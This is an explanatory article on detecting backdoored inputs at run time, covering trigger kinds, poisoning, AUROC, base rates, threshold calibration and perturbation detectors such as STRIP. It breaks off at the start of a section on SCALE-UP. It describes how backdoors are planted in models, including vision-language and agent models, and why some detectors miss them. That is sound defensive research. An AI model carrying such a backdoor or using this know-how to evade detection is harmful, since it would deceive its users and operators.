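# Detecting backdoored inputs at run time: what AUROC measures and why semantic triggers are hard to separate

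## What is a backdoored input, and what can a detector see?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model does what its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model produces an output that the attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be a few bright pixels in the corner of a photograph, or something common, such as a dog.

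An input-level detector helps defend a deployed model by giving each input a suspicion score as it arrives. Most research on these detectors concerns artificial marks, such as bright pixels. It is much less clear how well they work when the trigger is ordinary content that people photograph or write about anyway. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a trigger and what information the detector has.

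### Origins of the idea

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network, and so hires a trainer or downloads a trained network. The user tests the network on held-out examples and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. The paper shows that a malicious trainer can supply a network that passes this test but behaves as the trainer chooses on inputs with some secret property.

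Gu and colleagues' simplest demonstration used handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. In one version, the attacker wanted the network to read every marked digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99 per cent of them. It misread 0.48 per cent of clean digits, against 0.50 per cent for a normally trained network, so testing only on clean digits would not reveal the backdoor. They also checked that this corner is dark in every unaltered image, so the trigger could not appear by accident.

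A year later, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) described a backdoor that needs no artificial mark. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a central server averages the results. They found that a single dishonest participant could make the shared model classify green cars, or cars with a racing stripe, as birds. They called this a semantic backdoor, meaning that the model misbehaves on digital inputs that nobody has modified.

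### How a backdoor gets in, and how researchers measure it

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the answer they want, and the network learns that link during ordinary training, along with its proper task. An attacker who controls the checkpoint, the file that holds a trained model's numerical weights, can instead change the weights and pass the altered model on. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes both methods.

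The payload is the behaviour that the trigger switches on. In image classification, it is usually one fixed wrong label, which Li and colleagues call the target label. But the payload does not have to be an error. *Hidden Ads* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. When a user uploads a photograph of, say, food or an animal and asks for a recommendation, the backdoored model answers correctly and helpfully, then adds an advertising slogan.

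Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a set of test inputs:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ a test input, $y$ its correct label, and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger. The attacker wants both numbers high. A model with no backdoor can still have an attack success rate above zero, because some inputs already belong to the target class. When an older attack failed completely in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' setting, its success rate stayed at 10 per cent because a tenth of the images were of birds, the target class.

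The formula also requires an operation $T$. There is no such operation when the trigger is a car that was already green, so the experimenter has to find pictures of green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 50,000 in its training set. They held back three and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. The success rates near 100 per cent in that experiment are therefore based on very few distinct photographs.

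An attacker has more trouble keeping clean accuracy high when the trigger is ordinary content. If the backdoor mislabels every picture with a dog, and the user's test photographs include dogs, the test will reveal the errors. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a rare trigger, such as green cars in CIFAR-10. An accuracy test also misses the advertising backdoor, because the model's answers stay correct.

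### The kinds of trigger

Most of the literature concerns images, and the following names recur.

| Kind | What it consists of | Does someone have to alter the image file? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small fixed mark in one place, such as a square | Yes |
| Blended | A second picture or faint noise, mixed into the whole image | Yes |
| Warped | A slight geometric distortion of the image | Yes |
| Sample-specific | A pattern that differs from one image to the next | Usually |
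| Physical object | A real thing in front of the camera | No, but someone has to put it there |
| Semantic | Meaningful content, such as an object, an attribute or a topic | Not if the content is already in the scene |

The patch is the *BadNets* design. Blending came soon after, to make the mark harder for a person to notice. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) pointed out that most earlier triggers, visible or not, used the same pattern in every input, and that many defences relied on this. To test a physical trigger, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

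One trigger can belong to several of these categories because they are based on different properties: whether a person can see the trigger, whether it is the same every time, whether it exists outside the computer, and whether it means anything. Abbasi and colleagues list the eyeglass frames from an early attack on face recognition under both patch triggers and semantic triggers. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines all four properties in its title, where "compatible" means that a corresponding real object can work in place of the digital trigger.

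Text triggers vary in the same way. An attacker may have to insert a particular sentence into the input, or the trigger may be something people type unprompted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored a model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard, so that it completed certain ordinary sentences with a word the attacker chose.

### Added content and content that was already there

The word "semantic" covers cases that differ a lot from a detector's point of view.

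In some work, the attacker edits the trigger into an existing image. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes using image-editing software to make a person appear to wear black sunglasses. The sunglasses are meaningful content and look natural, but an unedited original exists, and the edit may have left traces in the pixels. The attacker can instead stage the scene and photograph it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns. The photograph is then unedited, but it shows something that hardly ever appears in ordinary users' inputs.

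The remaining case is a semantic trigger, which is content that already occurs in users' own inputs, such as the colour of a car. *XMAM* (2022), a paper on defending federated learning, says that a pattern trigger requires changes to the data both during training and when the model is in use, while a semantic trigger requires no change once the model is in use. An attacker who uses a semantic trigger therefore doesn't need to do anything after distributing the model.

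Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. They define a semantic backdoor through inputs that are natural but out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's normal task. They argue that an attacker has a motive to keep the overlap between these inputs and normal ones small, since otherwise the model would do worse at its normal task. This argument is reasonable when the payload is a wrong label, but much weaker when the payload is a slogan after a correct answer. Detection results for out-of-distribution content also may not carry over to content that users send every day, because an out-of-distribution input can look unusual without any knowledge of the backdoor.

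Two examples will serve for the whole subject. Imagine an app that answers questions about users' photographs, built on a backdoored model.

In the first version, the trigger is a small white square that someone has to add to the corner of the image. The square looks the same each time and has nothing to do with the scene, and removing it restores the original image.

In the other version, the trigger is the presence of a dog. The photographs are unedited, so there is no earlier picture without the dog to compare with. The dogs differ in breed, size and position, and a model that answers questions about photographs should react to them in normal use.

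A triggered input is any input that contains the trigger, whoever sent it and for whatever reason, and a benign input is one that counts as free of it. This seems obvious for the square, but when the trigger is a dog, a family snapshot with a dog in it is a triggered input to this model and a benign one to another. Nobody could tell from the photograph alone whether it is triggered. Li and colleagues make the general point by comparing a backdoor to a lock. The attack works only if the model has a backdoor, the input contains a trigger, and the two match.

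### Where a defender can step in

Defenders can look for backdoors in the training data, in the finished model, or in the inputs.

Filtering the training data means finding and removing the poisoned examples before the model learns from them. This requires access to the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model normally doesn't have.

Scanning a model means deciding whether it contains a backdoor. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer authority that orders a model from a training service, as a mystery shopper would. The authority has the clean training data and knows the training recipe, so it trains a small pool of clean and poisoned models, fewer than 30, and measures how far the delivered model is from the clean ones. This doesn't identify which future photographs will set the backdoor off. A scan of the weights can also miss a backdoor entirely, because the weakest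 attacker that Yao and colleagues consider writes only the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app gives to a general-purpose model.

Screening inputs at run time is the option left when a user can't alter the training data or the model. Li and colleagues describe what the user controls in three situations. A user who trains on someone else's dataset controls everything from the data onwards. A user who outsources training to a platform can still alter the model that comes back. A user who reaches a model only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a remote service, can alter neither the data nor the model, but still decides what happens to an input before the model receives it.

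### What the detector has to work with

Input-level detectors are usually trigger-agnostic, meaning that their designers do not assume that the trigger is known. If the operator knew that the trigger was a dog, an ordinary dog recogniser would find it. Without that knowledge, the detector has to rely on how the suspect model behaves, and detectors differ in how much of that behaviour they can observe.

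The defender sees at least the model's final output, which is a label or a piece of text. With somewhat more access, she also sees probabilities, which show whether the model was 99 per cent or 51 per cent sure. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates attackers who obtain confidence scores from those who obtain only labels. A defender who runs the model on her own machines can also record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes an input. Published detectors require different levels of access. For example, Abbasi and colleagues describe STRIP, which needs the probabilities, and TeCo, which needs only labels.

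The other resource is a set of clean samples, inputs that the defender trusts to be free of the trigger. Many methods, though not TeCo, use clean samples to establish what normal behaviour looks like and to choose the score above which an input counts as suspicious. If the trigger is the white square, almost any collection of photographs will do. Clean samples are harder to get if the trigger is the dog, because a few hundred holiday photographs will contain some dogs, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to remove them. The samples she uses to define normal behaviour will then include some that activate the backdoor.

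The detector gives each input a score, and researchers usually summarise a set of scores by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random benign one. In deployment, the system can respond to a high score by withholding the input from the model or by trying to repair it first. Februus, another method that Abbasi and colleagues cover, cuts out the suspicious region and paints in a plausible background. That makes sense when the trigger is a white square, but when the trigger is a dog, painting it out would ruin a photograph the user had asked about.

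A third option is to pass the input to a person, which takes labour. In the related field of phishing detection, NIST describes a commercial detector that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers identified 100 web pages that attackers had disguised to fool the detector. Abbasi and colleagues note that run-time checks also slow the service down and raise false alarms on unusual but legitimate inputs.

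Acting on a correct alarm can harm legitimate users when the trigger is ordinary content. A picture stamped with a white square probably comes from the attacker, so refusing it harms nobody else. If the trigger is a dog, however, a photograph containing one most likely comes from a customer. Refusing every such photograph would stop the backdoor, but the system would no longer answer questions about dogs. Yao and colleagues point out that blocking the conditions that set off their own advertising backdoor would also block much of what people use the assistant for.

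## How is a detector scored, and what does AUROC leave out?

A suspicion score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system treats an input as suspicious. Lowering the threshold stops more triggered inputs but also turns away more ordinary customers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Researchers can therefore use AUROC to compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold, but an operator still has to choose one to put a detector into use.

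### A curve from ten photographs

Suppose a detector scores ten photographs before they reach the app with the white-square backdoor. Five contain the square and score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The five benign ones score 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

The threshold starts so high that the detector flags nothing. It then drops past one score at a time, so the detector flags one more photograph at each step. The true positive rate is the share of triggered photographs flagged so far, and the false positive rate is the share of benign photographs flagged so far.

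| Score just passed | Kind of photograph | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | triggered | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | triggered | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | triggered | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.60 | benign | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | triggered | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | benign | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | triggered | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | benign | 1.0 | 0.8 |
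| 0.10 | benign | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each triggered photograph moves the curve up by 0.2, and each benign one moves it right by 0.2. Each move right adds a column of width 0.2 to the area under the curve. The column heights are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, so the area is 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84.

The same number comes from counting pairs. Five triggered and five benign photographs make 25 pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the triggered photograph has the higher score. The benign photograph at 0.60 has three triggered ones above it, the next two have four each, and the last two have five each. That makes 21 pairs out of 25, or 0.84. The two methods always agree, because the height of each column is the share of triggered inputs that score above that benign input. In symbols, with $S^+$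 the score of a random triggered input and $S^-$ that of a random benign one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[S^+ > S^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[S^+ = S^-]$$

The second term gives half credit for ties, which some detectors produce often. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens an image by several factors and scores it by the share of brightened copies that keep the original label. With five copies, only six scores are possible, so many inputs tie.

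AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the 0.84 unchanged. A detector can therefore have a perfect AUROC even if the operator doesn't know where to set the threshold.

### How far apart the scores are

It helps to know how much separation a given AUROC implies. Suppose that benign and triggered scores both follow bell curves of the same width, and let $d'$ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random triggered score and a random benign one then has average $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, because the two variances add. The probability that this difference is positive is

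$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The same assumptions fix how many triggered inputs the detector catches at a 1 per cent false positive rate. That threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average, so the detector catches a share of $\Phi(d' - 2.33)$.

| $d'$ | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught at a 1% false positive rate |
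|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

Under these assumptions, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 misses more than three in five triggered inputs at that threshold. The table is only a rough guide, because real scores may not follow bell curves.

### Scores below one half

An AUROC below 0.5 means that benign inputs tend to look more suspicious than triggered ones. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced TeCo, reports such cases for the older detector STRIP. STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the model's prediction stays unusually steady. Against an attack whose trigger pattern differs from image to image, STRIP's AUROC was 0.249 on one combination of network and dataset and 0.944 on another.

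A trigger-agnostic defender doesn't know which attack she faces, so she has to fix the direction of the score in advance. Reversing the score in the first case would give an AUROC of 0.751, but only someone who already knew which inputs were triggered would know to do this. With the same dataset and the same type of network, STRIP reached 0.955 against a different attack, and reversing the score there would have given 0.045.

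Reversing a score's direction after the test can also make an uninformative detector look useful. Such a detector has an AUROC below 0.5 about half the time, so a researcher who always reports the larger of the original and reversed values would make it look better than chance every time. A defender who expects triggered inputs to look odd in either direction can design a score that is high at both extremes, as long as she does so before the test, but she then has to accept false alarms at both extremes.

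### How much of the result is luck

A useless detector will rarely score exactly 0.5. If its scores carry no information, every ordering of the $m$ triggered and $n$ benign inputs is equally likely. The number of correctly ordered pairs then has an average of $mn/2$ and a variance of $mn(m+n+1)/12$. Dividing the count by the number of pairs, $mn$, gives the standard error of AUROC at chance, which is its typical distance from 0.5:

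$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

| Triggered inputs | Benign inputs | Standard error | Range within two standard errors | Probability that a useless detector exceeds 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 | less than 0.01% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 19% |
| 8 | 992 | 0.10 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 31% |

In the last row, someone collects 1,000 unedited photographs, eight of which happen to contain the trigger. The many benign photographs barely make the AUROC estimate more precise, because only eight photographs are triggered. In the example with ten photographs, the standard error is 0.19, and a random ordering reaches an AUROC of at least 0.84 about 5 per cent of the time.

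Guo and colleagues count any AUROC under 0.55 as a failure. This is a reasonable minimum for usefulness, but it doesn't test whether a detector beats chance. In their comparison, ShrinkPad scored 0.531 against a warping trigger on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. With that many clean images and as many backdoored ones, the standard error is 0.004, so ShrinkPad almost certainly beat chance, though by far too little to be useful. In a test with only 50 inputs of each kind, a detector that guesses at random would score above 0.55 about one time in five.

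The formula assumes independent inputs, and published test sets often break this assumption. Guo and colleagues added a slightly noisy copy of every test image, which doubled the number of inputs without adding new pictures. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a device by looking at screenshots. Its benign test sets, redrawn 20 times, hold 6,255 entries in total but only 1,526 distinct ones. Experimenters can estimate the error more realistically by repeatedly resampling the original images, keeping all versions of each one together, and recalculating AUROC each time.

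Even a correct standard error covers only the choice of inputs for one trained model. TeCo's AUROC against the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10 was 0.911 with one type of network and 0.682 with another, and testing more images on just one of them would not have shown this difference. The same problem is obvious when researchers classify whole models. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.817 from ten clean and ten backdoored networks. With that few networks, the standard error for a detector that guesses at random is 0.13.

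### Choices that move the number

Some triggered inputs fail to set off the payload. An experimenter can keep them as positives or drop them, and the effect on AUROC follows from simple arithmetic. If a share $a$ of the triggered inputs fire, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{fired}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{unfired}}$$

Guo and colleagues tested their detector on an attack that poisoned only 0.4 per cent of the training images and succeeded on under 70 per cent of triggered inputs. The detector's AUROC was above 0.95 on the triggered inputs that activated the backdoor and above 0.8 on all triggered inputs. We would expect about this difference if the inputs that failed to activate the backdoor looked exactly like benign ones, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. The lower figure is therefore compatible with a detector that works well whenever the backdoor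 is activated.

Kou and colleagues count only the steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action as positives. This leaves between 858 and 1,000 positives out of 1,000 for each attack. Their choice suits an operator who wants to prevent harm, because a trigger does no harm if the agent doesn't act on it. An operator who wants to notice someone probing the system would care about every input that contains the trigger. A paper can serve both operators by reporting the detector's score under each count, along with the attack success rate.

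AUROC also depends on how many of the benign images belong to the backdoor's target class. Suppose a model sorts images into ten equally common classes, and its backdoor makes it label triggered images "bird". A crude detector flags every image the model labels "bird". It catches every triggered image on which the backdoor works, and its only false alarms are on real birds, which are a tenth of the benign images. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. This would rise to 1.00 if the benign set had no birds and fall to 0.50 if it had only birds.

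A trigger-agnostic detector isn't given the target label, but its scores can still depend on the class. Guo and colleagues found that benign images from some classes keep their predicted labels much more consistently than others when brightened. They corrected for this with 100 benign images per class, which raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933. A stricter test compares triggered images with benign ones that the model gives the same label, so the detector can't separate them by label alone.

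Other differences between the triggered and benign inputs can also make detection easier or harder. *TokenScanner* (2026) looks for trigger words in prompts to image generators, including generators with small add-on files that teach them a new object or style. Harmless add-ons also have activation words, and detection was weaker when the benign prompts included some of them. In Kou and colleagues' test, the triggered screenshots came from episodes used in training, while the benign ones came from other episodes. They acknowledge that part of the separation could reflect this difference rather than the trigger.

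Most of these tests also start from a model that has a backdoor. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) criticises work that omits false positive rates for clean models. The criticism applies fairly strongly at run time, because an operator who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, and if it doesn't, every alarm is false.

Finally, papers usually average over several attacks, which can hide large differences between them. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, STRIP has AUROCs of 0.989, 0.971, 0.941, 0.671, 0.498 and 0.475 against six attacks, so it is excellent against half of them and useless against two. Its average of 0.758 suggests a mediocre detector. Without the two worst results, the average would have been 0.893. An attacker chooses which attack to use, so the worst result is more useful to an operator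 than the mean. Liu and colleagues also report the standard deviation across attacks, so readers can at least see that the results vary.

### Two detectors with the same area

AUROC gives weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent, including rates too high to use in practice, such as one that would reject half of a service's legitimate customer photographs. Two very different detectors can therefore have the same AUROC.

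Detector A gives 80 per cent of triggered inputs a higher score than any benign input, but can't distinguish the remaining 20 per cent from benign ones. Its curve rises straight up the left edge to 0.8, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. Detector B gives 80 per cent of benign inputs a lower score than any triggered input, but can't distinguish the remaining 20 per cent from triggered ones. Its curve climbs in a straight line from the bottom left corner, reaches the top at a false positive rate of 0.2, and stays there. The region above each curve is a triangle with area ½ × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90.

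| False positive rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

At a 1 per cent false positive rate, A catches sixteen times as many triggered inputs as B. B is better only for an operator who can tolerate false alarms on more than about 17 per cent of benign inputs.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate. They can also report a partial area, which is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false positive rate, divided by that rate. With the maximum set at 1 per cent, A's partial area is 0.80, B's is 0.025, and that of a detector that guesses at random is 0.005.

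Measures like these need many benign inputs. With 1,000 of them, the threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate depends on the ten that score highest. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ benign inputs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence, which is 0.3 per cent for 1,000 inputs.

*SpecGuard* (2026) reports both AUROC and false positive rates for a detector that compares a language model's output with that of a small clean model. Across four attacks, the detector's AUROC ranges from 0.929 to 0.974. At a threshold that catches 95 per cent of triggered prompts, it flags between 3.3 and 9.7 per cent of benign ones. *SpecGuard* describes this rate as manageable, but whether it is depends on how rare triggered prompts are.

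### When triggered inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of triggered inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of benign ones, and that one input in 10,000 is triggered. Among a million inputs, it will catch 95 of the 100 triggered ones and flag about 50,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Someone reviewing the alarms will look at more than 500 for each real trigger.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the share $\pi$ of inputs that are triggered:

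$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. AUROC does not depend on how rare the trigger is.

| Share of inputs that are triggered | Caught per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
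| 0.01% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of triggered inputs than an operator should expect from an artificial trigger. In *DetectViT* (2026), which tests a detector for image models, 5 per cent of inputs are triggered by default. *TokenScanner* reports an average precision of 96 per cent, a true positive rate of 95.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.65 per cent. These figures are consistent with a test set that has about as many triggered prompts as benign ones. If one prompt in 10,000 were triggered, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 0.26 per cent.

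At that frequency, a detector that catches 95 per cent of triggered inputs would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that it meets this rate would take more than 30,000 benign test inputs with no false alarms. I would be suspicious of claims about very low false positive rates unless the benign set is at least that large.

False alarms also add up when a system makes many decisions in a row. Kou and colleagues aim for a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent per step and pass flagged steps to a person. If false alarms were independent, they would interrupt about 18 per cent of harmless 20-step tasks at that limit.

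The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and it is more plausible for the white square than for the dog. If 5 per cent of users' photographs contained a dog, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but most of those correct alarms would still be for photographs from ordinary customers.

### Choosing a threshold without triggered examples

To calculate AUROC, a researcher needs examples of both triggered and benign inputs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only the benign ones, so she can't use the ROC curve to find the best threshold.

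Liu and colleagues' results show how much a detector's accuracy can depend on the threshold. They report TeCo's F1 score, a combination of precision and the true positive rate, at whichever threshold makes it highest. They then tried a single fixed threshold for all attacks, and TeCo classified an average of about 79 per cent of inputs correctly. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, with a convolutional network, TeCo's scores put inputs in nearly the right order, with an average AUROC of 0.969, but the fixed threshold was in the wrong place, so accuracy was only 65 per cent.

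*UMD* (2023) describes a similar failure in a method that scans whole models. Two simplified versions of the method flagged far too many clean models at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false positives, and one flagged every clean model. A much stricter threshold might have separated clean models from backdoored ones well, but the defender would have had no way to know which threshold to use.

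One solution is to fit a bell curve to the scores of clean samples and flag anything far into its tail. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, with a threshold that should flag 0.5 per cent of benign images. They warn that the real rate may differ because a small clean set doesn't determine the curve accurately, and their results suggest it was higher. With no attack present, turning the defence on lowered the network's accuracy from 91.4 to 89.0 per cent. The defence changes the answer only for images it flags, so it must have flagged at least 2.4 per cent of benign images, assuming both figures describe the same networks.

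A threshold based on ranks doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. Suppose the defender scores 1,000 clean inputs and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new clean input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001, or just under 1 per cent. Statisticians call this split-conformal calibration. Kou and colleagues use it for their 1 per cent limit, and *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses the same principle to look for poisoned pairs of images and captions.

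The calculation requires the old and new benign inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The 1 per cent false positive rate is an average over all the clean sets the defender might have drawn. With an unlucky set, her detector could have a rate of, say, 1.5 per cent for as long as she keeps that threshold.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, offer a guarantee for the particular clean set that the defender has. She chooses a maximum false positive rate $\alpha$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. With $n$ clean inputs, she then sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that

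$$\hat F_{\text{clean}}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat F_{\text{clean}}(\lambda)$ is the share of clean scores at or below $\lambda$. The square root is a safety margin, which allows for the difference between her sample and the population it came from. If new benign inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the scores are continuous, the false positive rate will be at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

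The margin is large at realistic sample sizes. With the 1,000 clean inputs that Xian and colleagues use by default and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.043, so the theorem covers only limits above 4.3 per cent. For a limit of 5 per cent, the defender has to choose a threshold that flags about 0.7 per cent of her clean set. A limit of 1 per cent would require roughly 18,450 clean inputs.

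This requirement comes mostly from the general inequality behind the formula. When the margin is larger than $\alpha$, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest clean score. For that threshold, the probability that the false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so 299 clean inputs are enough for a 1 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence. But such a high threshold may let more triggered inputs through.

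Neither approach guarantees that the detector will catch any triggered inputs. The theorem holds for any continuous score, even a random number, which would flag triggered and benign inputs equally often. Xian and colleagues explain that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the triggered inputs.

The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds if benign inputs change after calibration. For example, users may switch to phones with different cameras, or start sending more screenshots and fewer landscapes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a comparable problem in scanning models for backdoors. Its published false positive rate came from models trained in one way, and two of six clean models trained under other settings crossed the threshold. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues,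 2026), a defence for robots, sets the threshold from clean runs in the environment where the robot will work. This reduces the initial mismatch, but an operator would still need to recalibrate if the environment changed.

Calibration is harder when the trigger may already be in the clean set. Suppose the trigger is a dog, and 20 of the defender's 1,000 "clean" photographs contain one. Suppose also that her detector works perfectly and gives those 20 the highest scores. A threshold at the tenth-highest score falls midway through the dog photographs' scores, so the system will let through about half of the later photographs that contain dogs.

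## Why do perturbation tests catch pixel-level triggers?

Perturbation tests change an incoming image and check whether the model's answer changes too, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. They catch artificial marks because a planted mark tends to determine the prediction whatever the rest of the image shows. If a white square in the corner of a beach photograph forces a particular answer, disturbing the beach makes little difference, whereas without the square the answer depends on the beach.

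The dominance assumption is that the trigger almost alone determines the model's output on a triggered input. Attackers usually have a reason to make this true, because they want the trigger to produce the same label on any image. They therefore train the model on many different images that share only the trigger and the label. Clean training images don't contain the trigger, so they don't weaken its link to the label. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attacker's main strength, a trigger that works on any input, is therefore also a weakness.

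If the assumption holds, the output should stay the same when the rest of the image is damaged and change abruptly once the damage disables the trigger. Published detectors test for one or both of these effects.

### Overlaying other images

STRIP blends $N$ copies of the incoming image with different clean ones. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ on copy $n$, and there are $M$ classes, STRIP computes the Shannon entropy of each prediction and averages over the copies:

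$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

A low $H$ is suspicious. With ten classes, a copy has an entropy of about 0.1 bits if the model gives one class a probability of 99 per cent, 1 bit if it splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 3.3 bits if it splits it evenly among all ten.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the idea on handwritten digits, using a model with a backdoor that makes it classify any digit marked with a small square as a 7. The model's predictions varied when they blended an unmarked digit with each of 1,000 others, but were always 7 when they did the same with a marked digit.

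The formula measures how sure the model is about each copy, whereas this demonstration shows whether the label changes between copies. If the model were 99 per cent sure of a 3 on one copy and 99 per cent sure of a 5 on the next, both copies would have low entropy, even though the label had changed. STRIP works because blending two ordinary pictures usually leaves the model unsure, while a trigger keeps it sure despite the blending.

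Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each. They set the threshold from clean scores alone, allowing 1 per cent false alarms. STRIP missed no triggered images in four combinations and 1.85 per cent in the fifth, the square on handwritten digits, although Gao and colleagues write in the text that misses always stayed below 1 per cent at this false-alarm rate. Even when the trigger was a faint cartoon picture covering the whole image, every triggered image had lower entropy than every clean one. The margin was thin, as the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024 and the lowest clean entropy was 0.0035.

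STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending with another image. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a different run-time detector, shows cases where it doesn't. If the overlaid image is white where a white trigger is, the trigger disappears and the model stops giving the attacker's label. On some backdoored models for traffic signs and clothing, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that there may have been no threshold that separated them.

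Perturbation tests also rely on the trigger working on any picture. Gao and colleagues trained one model whose trigger succeeded on 98 per cent of images from seven classes, but on only 20 and 12 per cent of images from two others. This backdoor depends on both the trigger and the picture, so an overlay that obscures the picture can deactivate it. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images still differed visibly, but Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender would need triggered examples to use this difference.

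### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP needs no second picture, and it uses only the model's labels. Guo and colleagues call its score, the share of brightened copies that keep the original label, the scaled prediction consistency (SPC):

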